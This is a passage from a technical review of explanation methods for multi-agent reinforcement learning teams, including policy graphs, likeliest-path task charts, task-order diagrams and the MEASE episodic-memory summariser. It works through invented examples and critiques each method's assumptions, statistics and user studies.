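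*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies the same method to a single self-driving car. It converts the car's numeric controls into named maneuvers, such as turning left, and describes each situation with eleven features of the car, the map and other road users. These features were chosen from several candidate sets because they did best on the paper's own metrics, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. The method treats other road users as part of the car's surroundings, as it does the partner in Overcooked.

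### Two graphs and one team

Separate graphs can mislead just as the individual summaries of the two rescue vehicles can, and they let us work out the size of the error. Suppose two cooks are in the same abstract state, and each can fetch an onion (A), fetch a dish (B) or wait (C). They do (A, B) 40 percent of the time, (B, A) 30 percent and (B, C) 30 percent. B is again the most likely task for each cook (60 percent for the first, 40 percent for the second), although they never both do B.

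If both cooks acted from their own stochastic graphs, their choices would be independent, and the probability of each pair would be the product of the two:

| Pair | Real team | Two separate graphs |
|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 0% | 12% |
| (A, B) | 40% | 16% |
| (A, C) | 0% | 12% |
| (B, A) | 30% | 18% |
| (B, B) | 0% | 24% |
| (B, C) | 30% | 18% |

The pair of actions the team never takes becomes the surrogates' most common pair, and 48 percent of the time the surrogates do something the team never does. Greedy surrogates would both fetch a dish every time. This error would appear in a test where graphs replaced both cooks at once, but neither Overcooked paper describes one.

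The mismatch can arise even though each cook chooses its own action, because the predicates leave out information that both cooks respond to. Suppose the cook nearer the dishes always fetches a dish. Both networks receive the whole kitchen as input, but the predicates give only the next step toward the dishes, not the distance. Each graph therefore mixes situations where its cook is nearer with ones where it is farther away.

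*Action-Graph Policies* (2026) proves a general version of this point. In the proof, two agents must both match a value, 0 or 1, that they cannot observe. A joint policy with access to the value always succeeds. If the agents choose 1 independently, with fixed probabilities p and q, and both values are equally likely, they succeed with probability ½[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)], which is never more than one half. According to the proof, independent agents can reproduce a joint policy that always picks the same pair of actions. Separate graphs are therefore safe as long as the team follows one fixed plan in each abstract state.

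Partner predicates help only after the difference is visible. Once the first cook is holding a dish, the second cook's graph can show it doing something else. While both are empty-handed, the held-object predicate has the same value in all three cases. More detailed predicates, such as which cook is nearer, could separate them, but someone would have to know in advance that distance mattered. Boggess and colleagues avoid the problem by counting joint actions in one graph for the whole team, which keeps (A, B), (B, A) and (B, C) as separate edges.

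## One graph for the whole team, reduced to its likeliest path

Boggess and colleagues (2022) build a graph of the rescue team's joint actions, find the most probable path through it, and reduce that path to a small chart of completed tasks.

### Building the joint graph

Each robot has six predicates. Three record whether it has detected the victim, the obstacle or the fire, and three record whether it has completed the corresponding tasks. A robot can detect each of these only from a neighboring cell. The joint abstract state of the drone and the two ground vehicles is therefore a list of 18 yes-or-no values, with 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible combinations.

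A program counts recorded transitions as it does for the Overcooked graphs, but here each transition links two joint abstract states through a joint action. The recordings contained only 63 of the combinations, because a trained team tends to repeat itself and many combinations are impossible, such as one robot rescuing the victim alone. The 63 states had 577 transitions between them, about nine per state. Two moments in which the vehicles clear the obstacle count as different transitions if the drone flies north in one and east in the other.

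The researchers also built graphs for a warehouse simulation and a food-collecting game:

| Task | Robots | States reached | Transitions | States on likeliest path | Columns in chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 63 | 577 | 8 | 2 |
| Search and rescue | 4 | 732 | 5,048 | 23 | 4 |
| Search and rescue | 5 | 839 | 4,985 | 24 | 4 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 16 | 387 | 5 | 1 |
| Warehouse | 19 | 114 | 1,500 | 15 | 2 |
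| Food collecting | 4 | 15 | 355 | 5 | 1 |
| Food collecting | 9 | 482 | 5,841 | 13 | 2 |

The size of the graph depends more on the task and the predicates than on the number of robots. The graph for nineteen warehouse robots had 114 states, while the graph for five rescue robots had 839. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) kept only the completion predicates, and its graph for three rescue robots had 28 states and 127 transitions.

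A laptop produced every chart in less than a second. However, no chart has more than four columns, so these tests provide little evidence about long missions with many tasks. In *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess (2025) says that presenting so much information is itself difficult when a team is large.

The method treats the team as following one joint policy, but it needs only a recording of what every robot did at each step. The researchers trained their robots with Shared Experience Actor-Critic, which Boggess and colleagues later classified as producing robots that act on their own observations.

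### From the graph to a chart

The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its transitions. The program gives each transition the weight −log(probability), so the path with the largest product has the smallest sum of weights. For example, a path with transition probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a product of 0.40 and a sum of 0.92, while a path with two transitions of 0.6 has a product of 0.36 and a sum of 1.02. Because the weights are never negative, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm can find the path with the smallest sum.

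The path runs from the initial state to a goal state in which all tasks are complete. The program goes through the states on the path and adds a column to the chart only for those in which at least one robot completes a task. Robots that complete a task together appear with the same task in the same column.

In the three-robot example, the likeliest path has eight states, and the chart has three columns:

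| Robot | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | victim | | fire |
| Vehicle 1 | | obstacle | |
| Vehicle 2 | victim | obstacle | |

The drone and the second vehicle rescue the victim, the two vehicles clear the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire. (The paper's own list of sizes gives this chart only two columns.)

It is unclear how the procedure avoids repeating tasks. A completion predicate must stay true after its task is done, or no single state could record that the whole mission is complete. But the program adds a task wherever its predicate is true, which would repeat the task in every later column. In the 2023 version, predicates also stay true, but each state has a label that names only the newly completed task, which solves the problem.

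Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, this method includes a joint state in the summary if the team earned a reward for a task there. The chart makes cooperation easy to see, but it leaves out the drone's search for the victim, any wait for a partner, and every failed attempt. It also shows who did each task on one path, which is easy to confuse with who has to do it. For example, the second vehicle helps with the victim here, but the first could have done so equally well. The order of tasks is ambiguous in the same way. The team has to clear the obstacle before fighting the fire because the obstacle blocks the way, but rescuing the victim first may be a habit.

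Because the path must end in a goal state, the chart always shows a successful mission. If the team finished the mission in only one run out of ten, the user would still see all three tasks completed, and if the team never finished, there would be no path to draw.

### When the likeliest path is untypical

Suppose a team follows strategy A in 30 percent of its runs, always in the same way. In the other 70 percent it follows strategy B, which has fourteen variants that each occur in 5 percent of all runs. The likeliest path is A, because it occurs in 30 percent of runs and each variant of B in only 5 percent. The chart therefore shows A, although the team uses B more than twice as often.

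The variants may differ only in ways a user doesn't care about. For example, two runs take different paths if the drone detects the victim just before the vehicle in one and just after it in the other, or if an idle robot moves in a different direction. Larger teams have more idle robots and more possible orders of detection, so runs of the same strategy are spread over more paths. In effect, the method is biased toward the strategy the team carries out with the least variation.

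A path's probability also shrinks with its length. If every step has probability 0.9, a path of eight states has probability 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and one of 24 states has 0.9²³ ≈ 0.09. Boggess and colleagues report the lengths of their most likely paths but not the probabilities, and the chart does not show them either. A reader cannot tell whether the path shown is what the team does half the time or once in a thousand runs.

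Sparse recordings could make the choice even worse. The researchers evaluated each team for at most 10,000 steps. The graph for five rescue robots has 4,985 transitions, so on average each occurred about twice at most, and many probably occurred only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team's usual route has 24 states and each step along it has probability 0.6. The route's probability is then 0.6²³, or about 0.000008. Suppose also that one run in 400 leaves the route at the first step and then passes through states that no other run visited, staying one step in each. Each later step has an estimated probability of 1 because no other transition was recorded from those states, so the whole path has a probability of 0.0025. The likeliest path would then be this one unusual run, rated about 300 times as probable as the team's usual route.

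### What the probabilities count

Boggess and colleagues estimate the probability of each transition by counting frequencies, but they do not state in the 2022 paper what they divide the counts by. In the Overcooked graphs, an edge's probability is its count divided by the number of times the agent was in the abstract state, so it includes how often the policy picks that action. Dividing instead by the number of times the team took that joint action in that state would give the probability of the next state given the joint action, regardless of how often the policy picks it.

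The 2022 paper describes the result as the most probable sequence of decisions under the policy, which fits only the first calculation. The 2023 paper builds its graph by the same method but defines the transition function as a probability distribution over next states for each state and joint action, which is the second calculation.

The difference can change the chart. Suppose the recordings contain 100 visits to the same joint abstract state, in which the team can head for the victim or for the obstacle:

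| Joint action | Times taken | Times it led to a detection | Divided by all visits | Divided by times taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the victim | 90 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Head for the obstacle | 10 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

Under the second calculation, the path goes to the obstacle, which the team chose one time in ten. The path would show the joint actions with the most predictable results, whether or not the team usually takes them. This is not a problem in the 2023 paper, which uses the graph to check whether the team could carry out a user's proposed plan, so a path only needs a probability above zero.

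The first calculation has a different weakness, which particularly affects teamwork. Most steps in a grid world change no predicate, because a robot is just crossing a room or waiting. If the program counts these steps, as the paper's description implies, then the longer the team stays in a state, the lower the probability of each transition out of it. Suppose that in 70 percent of runs the drone finds the victim and hovers until a vehicle arrives, so the team spends ten steps in that abstract state. In the other 30 percent, the vehicles find the obstacle first and start clearing it after two steps. The path through the victim scores 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07, and the path through the obstacle scores 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15. The chart would show the less common plan because the robots spend less time waiting for each other in it.

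### Counting whole runs instead

Boggess and colleagues call their graph and summary sound, meaning that every transition in the graph corresponds to at least one step the program recorded. This guarantee covers only single steps, so the most likely path, like the paths in the Overcooked graphs, may join parts of different runs.

Suppose the rescue team always assigns the victim to the drone and the second vehicle, and its runs divide as follows:

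| Share of runs | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | victim | obstacle | vehicle 1 puts out the fire |
| 30% | obstacle, after the drone has found the victim | victim | drone puts out the fire |
| 30% | obstacle, before any robot has found the victim | victim | drone puts out the fire |

Once the team has finished two tasks, the 18 predicates can have the same values in all of these runs, so the runs meet in one joint abstract state. From there, the drone puts out the fire 60 percent of the time. The team is most likely to reach that state by rescuing the victim first, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.3 for each of the other two ways. The likeliest path therefore starts with rescuing the victim and ends with the drone putting out the fire, with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each step occurs in some run, but no run has them in that order. A joint graph thus prevents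 false combinations across robots at one moment, but not over time.

A simpler procedure would avoid most of these problems. A program could draw a chart for every recorded run, count how often each chart occurs, and print each chart's share of the runs next to it. In the example, the chart with the obstacle first and the drone at the fire would account for 60 percent of the runs, and the impossible chart would not appear. Time spent waiting would not matter, and the program could report failed missions as a separate category with their own share.

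This works as long as runs that a user would consider the same produce the same chart. For robots that act independently, Boggess and colleagues later suggested reporting the most frequent summary of a whole episode. In their largest rescue scenario, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different summaries, so there was no most frequent one. In such cases, similar runs need to be grouped, as Pandya and colleagues do with strategy clusters.

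Researchers who verify computer systems met the same problem earlier. When they want to show an engineer how a system with random behavior violates a requirement, the most probable path to the fault can mislead. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Andrés, D'Argenio and van Rossum, 2008) gives a small example. The system takes one branch with probability 0.4 and the other with 0.6, and both lead to the fault. The six most probable paths all take the less likely branch. In the other branch, the system tends to stay in one state for a long time, so its runs have many different lengths, and each length counts as a separate path with a tiny probability.

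Andrés and colleagues treat each such loop as a single transition, group the paths that behave alike outside the loops, and rank the groups by total probability. The two branches then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. For a rescue team, this method would remove the penalty for waiting, but merging variants that differ in which robot detects the victim first would still require coarser predicates.

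Showing more paths is a weaker remedy. With the same −log weights, the k-th most probable path is the k-th shortest, so a program can easily list the next most probable paths too. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) explains this equivalence for systems without choices of action. For the team with two strategies, the top three paths would have probabilities of 30, 5 and 5 percent. The user would at least see that the list covers only 40 percent of the runs, but not that the rest all follow strategy B.

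The 2023 paper describes the chart more cautiously, presenting it to users as a summary of "one possible execution" of the policy. It also acknowledges that the recorded graph may not contain everything the team can do.

### The chart against an animation

Boggess and colleagues tested the charts with 116 people recruited through university mailing lists, two thirds of them aged 18 to 24. Each participant answered two multiple-choice questions about a rescue team using charts and two using animations, and earned a bonus for correct answers. The missions took place in grid worlds of 3 × 6 and 6 × 6 cells. The researchers varied which questions went with which format. (The paper also generates sentences that answer users' questions about the team, which the same people tested separately.)

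Participants answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations. They also rated both formats on seven qualities, including satisfaction and trust. The charts scored significantly higher only on completeness, or whether they gave all the information needed to answer the questions. The animations averaged slightly higher on understanding, reliability and trust, but not significantly. The researchers suggest that people like to watch the robots move, even though a chart is faster to read.

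The paper describes a paired test, which would have 115 degrees of freedom with 116 people, but it reports 462. That number matches an unpaired test on individual answers, since 116 people gave four answers each, or 464 in total, and comparing two separate groups of answers leaves two fewer degrees of freedom. The 2023 study, with 88 people, reported the expected 87. Treating answers from one person as independent overstates the certainty of the result, but the effect is large enough to hold up anyway. Counting only one observation per person and format would lower the test statistic from 15.8 to about 11.

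The standard deviations are harder to explain. For scores between 0 and 2 with a mean of 1.8, the largest possible standard deviation is √(1.8 × 0.2) = 0.6, which is what the paper reports for the charts. Taken literally, this means 90 percent of participants answered both questions correctly and the other 10 percent got both wrong. Rounding allows a few exceptions, but an error in the reported figure seems more likely. For the animations, a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.4 imply that about five in six participants got exactly one question right. If those figures are correct, perhaps one question in each pair was easy to answer from the animation and the other almost impossible. The charts' advantage would then come mostly from the harder questions.

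A sample question from the study asks which robots are required to remove an obstacle and offers every combination of the three robots as an answer. Participants can read the answer from one column of a chart, but with an animation they have to notice the moment and remember it. The question is also worded as if the robots that did a task are the ones required for it. This is true of an obstacle that takes both ground vehicles, but not of the victim, where someone who reads the chart the same way would wrongly conclude that the second vehicle is required.

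The animation showed the same likeliest path as the chart. Boggess and colleagues took the idea of an animation from HIGHLIGHTS, but they played the whole path instead of selecting clips by importance. The study is therefore good evidence that a chart conveys who worked with whom better than an animation does, but it does not test whether the likeliest path was the right one to present. To test that, one group could see a chart of the likeliest path and another a chart of the most frequent whole run, and both could predict what the team will do in runs they have not seen. The two groups would differ most for a team like the one with fourteen variants of its main strategy.

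## Task-order diagrams for agents that act independently

The 2022 chart depends on a record of what the whole team did at each step. When robots act independently, each may have only a log of its own observations, actions and rewards. In 2025, Boggess and colleagues proposed building a diagram from these separate logs. It shows which robots completed each task, and the order of the tasks as far as the logs determine it. (The paper also uses the diagrams to answer users' "when", "why not" and "what" questions.)

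### Tasks without a common clock

In this invented example, the rescue team has a fourth task, surveying the roof. A program works out from the rewards and state changes in each log which tasks that robot completed:

| Robot | Tasks in its log, in order |
|---|---|
| Drone | victim, roof |
| Vehicle 1 | obstacle, fire |
| Vehicle 2 | victim, obstacle |

Each robot counts time from its own start, so the drone's step 40 and the first vehicle's step 40 may be different moments. The logs therefore do not show whether the drone surveyed the roof before the first vehicle put out the fire.

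Tasks that robots do together connect their logs, because the method assumes that all the robots involved finish such a task at the same moment. The drone and the second vehicle logged the same rescue. The second vehicle then cleared the obstacle with the first vehicle, which put out the fire afterward. The team therefore finished the rescue before putting out the fire, although no robot did both.

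The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of tasks have a definite order and others have none. Here the logs determine the order of four of the six pairs. They do not show whether the drone surveyed the roof before or after the vehicles cleared the obstacle, or before or after the first vehicle put out the fire.

The same problem arises in networks of computers. In *Time, clocks, and the ordering of events in a distributed system* (1978), Leslie Lamport showed that "happened before" gives only a partial order of the events in such a network. Two events are ordered if they happen on the same computer, or if a chain of messages leads from one to the other. A task that robots do together links their sequences of tasks, as a message links events on different computers.

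A simulator has a common clock, and the 2022 method relied on it. That clock would put the roof task either before or after the fire task, but the order might be a coincidence that reverses in the next run. Leaving the two tasks unordered avoids implying that the agents planned the order.

### Building the diagram

A Hasse diagram shows a partial order with as few arrows as possible. If one arrow leads from the victim to the obstacle and another from the obstacle to the fire, the diagram omits an arrow from the victim to the fire because the other two already imply that order.

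The program begins with an empty start node and goes through the logs one robot at a time:

1. The drone's first task is the victim, so the program adds a node for the victim, labels it "drone", and draws an arrow to it from the start. It then adds a node for the roof, with an arrow from the victim.
2. The first vehicle's log adds a node for the obstacle, with an arrow from the start, and a node for the fire, with an arrow from the obstacle.
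3. The second vehicle's first task is the victim, which already has a node, so the program adds "vehicle 2" to its label. It does the same at the obstacle, and draws a new arrow from the victim to the obstacle.
4. The program checks every arrow and removes it if another route connects the same two nodes. The arrow from the start to the obstacle goes, because the route through the victim also leads there.

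Four of the five arrows remain:

| Task | Robots | Arrow from |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | drone, vehicle 2 | start |
| Roof | drone | victim |
| Obstacle | vehicle 1, vehicle 2 | victim |
| Fire | vehicle 1 | obstacle |

The branch after the victim means that the team worked on two sequences of tasks in parallel, with no known order between them. Nodes with several robots mark tasks that those robots did together. The order in which the program reads the logs does not affect the result.

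The arrow that disappeared in the last step came from the second vehicle's log, the only one in which the rescue comes before the obstacle is cleared. Clearing the obstacle was the first vehicle's first task, so that vehicle's log contains nothing earlier.

Boggess and colleagues suggest that users of a large system could restrict the summary to nearby robots or to certain tasks. They propose leaving out the rest while the program extracts the task sequences, but this can lose information about order. If a user cares only about the victim and the fire, for example, the obstacle is left out. Nothing then connects the first vehicle's log to the others, and the diagram no longer shows that the rescue came first. Building the full diagram and hiding nodes afterwards would avoid this.

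### What the guarantee covers

A diagram is correct and complete if, for each robot, no path through it puts that robot's tasks in an order that contradicts its log, and at least one path contains the robot's full log.

In the example, if we keep only the first vehicle's tasks on the path through the victim, the obstacle and the fire, we get "obstacle, fire", which is its whole log. Doing the same for the second vehicle gives its whole log, "victim, obstacle". The drone's whole log appears on the other branch.

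The paper proves that the algorithm always produces a correct and complete diagram of a single episode. The diagram is correct because the algorithm draws an arrow from one task to another only when some robot did the first and then the second. Every arrow, and therefore every path, points forward in time, so no path can reverse the order of two tasks done by the same robot.

Completeness holds because the program connects each robot's consecutive tasks and removes an arrow only if a longer path connects the same two nodes. That path can add only tasks completed between those two. The robot completed none of the added tasks, since its two tasks are consecutive in its log, so the path preserves the robot's task sequence.

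The proof relies on each task happening once. The program merges tasks by name, so if two robots each inspected the stairs at different times, it would record one joint inspection. If one robot inspected the stairs and then the roof, and the other did the reverse, the arrows would form a loop. Numbering the repeated tasks would fix this, as long as the logs make clear which inspection is which.

These properties are also weaker than they sound, because they concern one robot at a time. Three separate lists, one for each robot, would be correct and complete but show no cooperation. An invented arrow from the roof to the fire would also satisfy both properties, because no robot did both tasks and each robot's own sequence would stay intact. The algorithm merges shared tasks and draws only arrows that a log supports, but the theorem does not guarantee either behavior.

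The diagram misses some real dependencies between robots. Suppose the first vehicle stands on a plate that holds a door open while the drone flies through to survey a room. The two logs have no task in common, so the diagram leaves these two tasks unordered, although the survey depended on the plate. The open door orders the tasks as a message would in Lamport's scheme, but the algorithm has no record of it. This could matter in Pressure Plate, one of the paper's four test games, where agents open doors for one another.

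Like the 2022 chart, the diagram does not show whether the order of tasks was required or just habitual, or whether another robot could have replaced the one that did a task.

### Eight nodes against 534

The researchers compared the diagrams with a baseline adapted from the single-agent method CAPS. For each robot, they drew a separate graph of the task sequences it followed in 100 episodes, marked the sequences with their probabilities, and placed the graphs side by side. The results for the largest version of each game were:

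| Game | Robots | Tasks | Nodes in one diagram | Arrows in one diagram (average) | Baseline nodes | Baseline arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7.88 | 534 | 525 |
| Food collecting | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10.83 | 723 | 714 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 19 | 1,274 | 1,270 |
| Pressure Plate | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 265 | 258 |

The comparison favors the diagrams because the 8 nodes describe an average episode, while the 534 nodes cover everything the nine robots did in 100 episodes. A separate diagram for each episode would take 800 nodes in search and rescue and 2,000 in the warehouse, more than the baseline in both.

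The number of nodes in a diagram is also fixed in advance, with one for each completed task plus one for the start. It therefore can't be used to judge how simple the team's behavior is, although it indicates that the teams completed every task in the recorded episodes. How the diagrams look for teams that often fail is an open question. In principle, they should handle failure better than the 2022 chart, which always ends in success, because a task that nobody completed would have no node.

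The baseline is larger than it needs to be. In every comparison, its nodes outnumber its arrows by exactly the number of robots, as happens when each robot's graph is a tree that branches wherever two runs differ and never rejoins. Such a graph is closer to a list of every recorded sequence than to a CAPS graph, and it keeps growing as the robots run more episodes. A baseline that merged similar situations would have been a harder test.

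The arrows show more about teamwork than the nodes do. Every task needs at least one incoming arrow, so a diagram of 19 tasks has at least 19 arrows. The warehouse diagrams average exactly 19 arrows, so no task in any of them has more than one incoming arrow. This is probably because the four robots pick up and deliver items alone. If so, each diagram is just four separate lists of tasks that begin at the start node, and the method adds nothing to the robots' own logs, as expected when there is no cooperation to show.

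These teams learned with Shared Experience Actor-Critic, as in the 2022 work. The researchers also tried an algorithm that trains each robot separately and treats the others as part of the environment. With this algorithm, the diagrams were about the same size, averaging 7.79 arrows in search and rescue, while the baseline shrank to 350 nodes. The algorithm did not converge in the largest food and warehouse settings, so the researchers used smaller settings for those two tasks.

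The program processed 100 episodes in under a second in every game. The search for redundant arrows makes the worst-case running time grow with the fourth power of the number of tasks, but this hardly matters with 19 tasks.

### Choosing one diagram out of a hundred

Showing the most frequent diagram, as Boggess and colleagues suggest, does not work for the nine-robot rescue team, because its 100 episodes all produced different diagrams. If one diagram described 5 percent of the team's runs, it would have a 96 percent chance of appearing at least twice in 100 episodes, so even the most common diagram probably describes less than 5 percent of runs.

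Part of the reason is that the diagrams include the robots' names. If any one of nine robots could do each of seven tasks, there would be 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) ways to assign the tasks, before counting the different orders. Two runs with the same task order count as different if they used different robots for even one task.

The 100 diagrams have only six different numbers of arrows, which Boggess and colleagues present as a sign of regular structure. They do not propose choosing a diagram by its number of arrows, and this would be a poor method because different task orders can have the same number. Four tasks in strict sequence need four arrows, and so do four tasks that four robots do in parallel. In the warehouse, every diagram has 19 arrows, so grouping by that number would put all the runs in one group.

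Counting the differences between diagrams would work better. For two runs, a program could count the pairs of tasks whose order differs (before, after or unordered) and add the number of tasks done by different robots. The table compares three invented runs of the rescue team, the first of which is the one in the example above:

| Run | Change from run 1 | Arrows | Differences from run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
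| 1 | none | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | vehicle 1 helps with the victim instead of vehicle 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | the drone surveys the roof before the rescue | 4 | 3 |

These three diagrams are unrelated under exact matching and the same when compared by number of arrows. Counting the differences places the first two runs close together and the third farther away. In run 3, surveying the roof comes before all the other tasks, which changes three of the six pairs.

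The program could then show the run that differs least from the others, which would at least be something the team did. If the team has two distinct strategies, this run would represent only one, so the program should first group the runs, as Pandya and colleagues do, and print each group's share of the total. Treating identical vehicles as interchangeable would further reduce the variety among runs, though a user who has to send a particular vehicle somewhere may need its name. Nobody appears to have tested such a measure on these diagrams.

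A summary could also report how often each pair of tasks occurs in each order. Seven tasks have only 21 pairs, and "victim before fire in 92 of 100 runs" is easy to understand. But a reader who combines the separate percentages can arrive at a plan that the team never follows, as with the two rescue vehicles. The percentages would therefore suit questions about two tasks better than questions about a whole mission.

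### The study with 20 people

Boggess and colleagues recruited 20 people, with an average age of about 23, through university mailing lists. Each participant used both methods, in random order. For each method, they saw two summaries and answered three questions about each: which agents could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether the order of two tasks was fixed.

A program converted each Hasse diagram into a table of which robot does which task, plus a list of rules about task order, and participants saw these instead of the diagram. The screen showed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes with their shares, and a red border marked the most frequent one. The study is therefore evidence about the tables and rules, not about whether people can read the diagrams.

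The baseline showed the robots' graphs side by side, each with that robot's most likely task sequence highlighted. To find out which robots worked together, participants had to look for the same task in several graphs, which the researchers describe as mentally demanding. The highlighted sequences may also be incompatible with one another.

On average, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the baseline (p ≤ 0.01). The effect size, d, was 0.96, so the average improvement was about as large as the spread of improvements between participants. They took about as long with either method, but were faster with the new one on some questions, such as those about likelihood.

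Participants rated the two methods similarly on seven qualities, including understanding, satisfaction and trust. The new method was significantly better only on completeness (p ≤ 0.04), which is weak evidence given seven comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real differences, at least one would reach p < 0.05 about 30 percent of the time. Doing better with the new method did not make participants like it much more, even though they knew how many questions they had answered correctly when they gave their ratings. The researchers suggest that this is because people were used to flowcharts like the baseline's.

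In an earlier outline of this work, Boggess described position overlay, another way to present the summaries that can be used in augmented reality. In a study, it reportedly improved both performance and satisfaction. Perhaps satisfaction depends more on the presentation than on the underlying method.

The new method may have improved accuracy because it kept joint plans intact, because it replaced hundreds of nodes with three short tables, or because it stated the order of tasks in words. To separate these causes, researchers could show both groups the same kind of table, made from whole runs for one group and from each robot's most likely sequence for the other.

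The three plans are also not enough to fully answer the study's questions. Even if the drone doesn't fight the fire in any of them, it may do so in other runs. A task that comes first in all three may come second in other runs, so the plans don't establish that the order is fixed. For the question about likelihood, suppose the most frequent plan makes up 20 percent of runs and sends the drone to the fire, while the next two make up 15 percent each and send the first vehicle. Someone who reads only the most frequent plan, marked with a red border, would answer "the drone", although the first vehicle leads by 30 percent to 20 across the three plans and the other half of the runs could favor either.

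In the rescue setting with nine robots, the same screen would show three plans picked arbitrarily from 100, each labeled 1 percent.

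## MEASE: extracting joint action sequences from recorded episodes

MEASE (Multi-agent Episodic Action Sequence Explanation) condenses recordings of each agent's action at each step into a short list, such as "steps 1 to 3, west; steps 4 to 6, south and north". Unlike task-order diagrams, it does not need a record of completed tasks, and unlike policy graphs, it does not need predefined predicates.

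A group at Singapore Management University developed the method in three papers. *Towards Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used a longer mission with the same units. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) revised the memory model and added two simulated robot tasks.

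### Storing episodes as categories

The memory model, EM-ART 2, belongs to an older family of neural networks based on adaptive resonance theory. These networks learn by sorting inputs into categories, and a person can read each stored category directly. In MEASE, an event is one time step of the whole team. It records who acted, what each agent did and when. The program handles each event as follows:

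1. It finds the stored category closest to the event.
2. It checks whether the match reaches a threshold called the vigilance.
3. If so, it merges the event into that category. Otherwise it tries the next closest, and if none passes, it creates a new category.

The match between an event x and a category w, both lists of numbers, is m = |x ∧ w| / |x|. Here x ∧ w is the list of the smaller number at each position, and |·| is the sum of a list.

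In an invented example, a category has four tanks driving west, and in a new event three drive west and one drives north. If we ignore time, the match is 3/4 = 0.75. At a vigilance of 0.7, the program merges the event into the category, which at the highest learning rate becomes "three tanks west, the fourth unspecified". At a vigilance of 0.8, the program creates a new category for the event. Raising the vigilance therefore produces more categories, each of them narrower.

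A second layer groups whole episodes. Each event's value in this layer shrinks as later events arrive, which preserves the order of events. A label records whether the team won. The program compares episodes by cosine similarity, which here ranges from 0 for episodes with no events in common to 1 for identical ones.

The 2026 paper covers four scenarios. In Balance, three robots push a platform upward against gravity to bring a ball to a target. In Joint Passage, two robots must get past barriers together. In 4t1sp and 4t8sp, four StarCraft tanks fight an enemy force while driving to one target or through eight points. The researchers trained every team with QMIX and report recording 1,000 episodes per scenario.

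| Scenario | Agents | Recorded events | Event categories | Episode categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 | 99,964 | 3,883 | 59 |
| Joint Passage | 2 | 100,000 | 3,405 | 149 |
| 4t1sp | 4 | 37,647 | 8,012 | 48 |
| 4t8sp | 4 | 44,500 | 17,608 | 58 |

Wai and colleagues set the vigilance for events to 1.0, so two events match only if they have the same joint action at the same step. The first layer therefore only removes duplicates, and the second layer, with a vigilance of 0.25, does all the generalizing. Ignoring the order values, two 100-step runs would reach that threshold with only 25 events in common. Each episode category is a running average of the runs merged into it, so a strategy extracted from a category may combine parts of different runs, as the most likely path through a joint graph can. The paper does not report how many episodes each category covers, so readers cannot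 tell how typical a strategy is.

The last row of the table is puzzling. If 1,000 episodes produced 44,500 events, they would average 44.5 steps each, but the one 4t8sp run the researchers show takes 254 steps. If that length is typical, the memory holds about 175 episodes.

According to *A Stabilized Feedback Episodic Memory (SF-EM) and Home Service Provision Framework* (2019), the original EM-ART also gives each memory a strength that rises with use and fades without it, and deletes memories that become too weak. The published steps of EM-ART 2 do not include this forgetting mechanism. Its absence is probably an advantage for a summary, since a team's rare episodes may include its failures.

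### One typical event per window

The program next divides the episode into equal windows and reduces each one to a single typical event. The user sets the number of windows, called the abstraction factor. With 10 windows, a 100-step episode has 10 steps per window.

The typical event is a weighted average of the stored events, Σ wⱼTⱼ / Σ Tⱼ, where the weight Tⱼ measures how well event j's time fits the window. As printed, the formula includes events outside the window. When the window is the first tenth of the episode, an event inside it has a weight of 0.9, but one six tenths of the way through still has a weight of 0.4. The published results change sharply from one window to the next, so the program presumably ignores events outside the window, as the paper's text implies.

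In the first 10 steps of a recorded Balance run, the second and third robots push up and to the left every time. The first robot pushes straight up five times, up and to the right three times, and up and to the left twice. If averaging keeps each robot's most frequent action, the typical event is "up, up-left, up-left". This loses the first robot's switching between directions, which may be how it keeps the platform level. It would also lose a single decisive step, even if the whole team took it together.

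These summaries mark when actions happen by step number. This is informative in a StarCraft battle that starts the same way each time, because the tanks are in nearly the same situation at step 4 of every run. In Balance, the objects start in random places, so step 40 of one run may have little in common with step 40 of another. The memory does not describe the situation, so the summary cannot state that the tanks spread out because the enemy came into range. Wai and colleagues list adding state information as future work.

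### Keeping what several agents do alike

The last stage, Multi-agent Action Sequence Abstraction (MASA), has two steps:

1. In each window, the program keeps every action that at least M agents share. If no action reaches M, it drops the whole window.
2. It goes through the remaining windows in order and merges neighbors that have the same actions. Each entry in the final list consists of a pattern, the number of windows merged and the time interval.

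Wai and colleagues use M = 2. The 2023 paper contains the clearest example, a battle between two groups of four identical tanks. It shows the typical events before and after this stage:

| Steps | Typical action of each tank | Entry in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | west, west, west, west | west |
| 4–6 | south, north, north, south | south and north |
| 7–9 | west, west, west, west | west |
| 10–12 | east, east, east, east | east |
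| 13–15 | all attack enemy 0 | attack enemy 0 |
| 16–18 | all attack enemy 3 | attack enemy 3 |
| 19–21 | attack enemies 1, 3, 1, 1 | attack enemy 1 |
| 22–24 | attack enemies 1, 1, 2, 1 | (merged with the entry above) |
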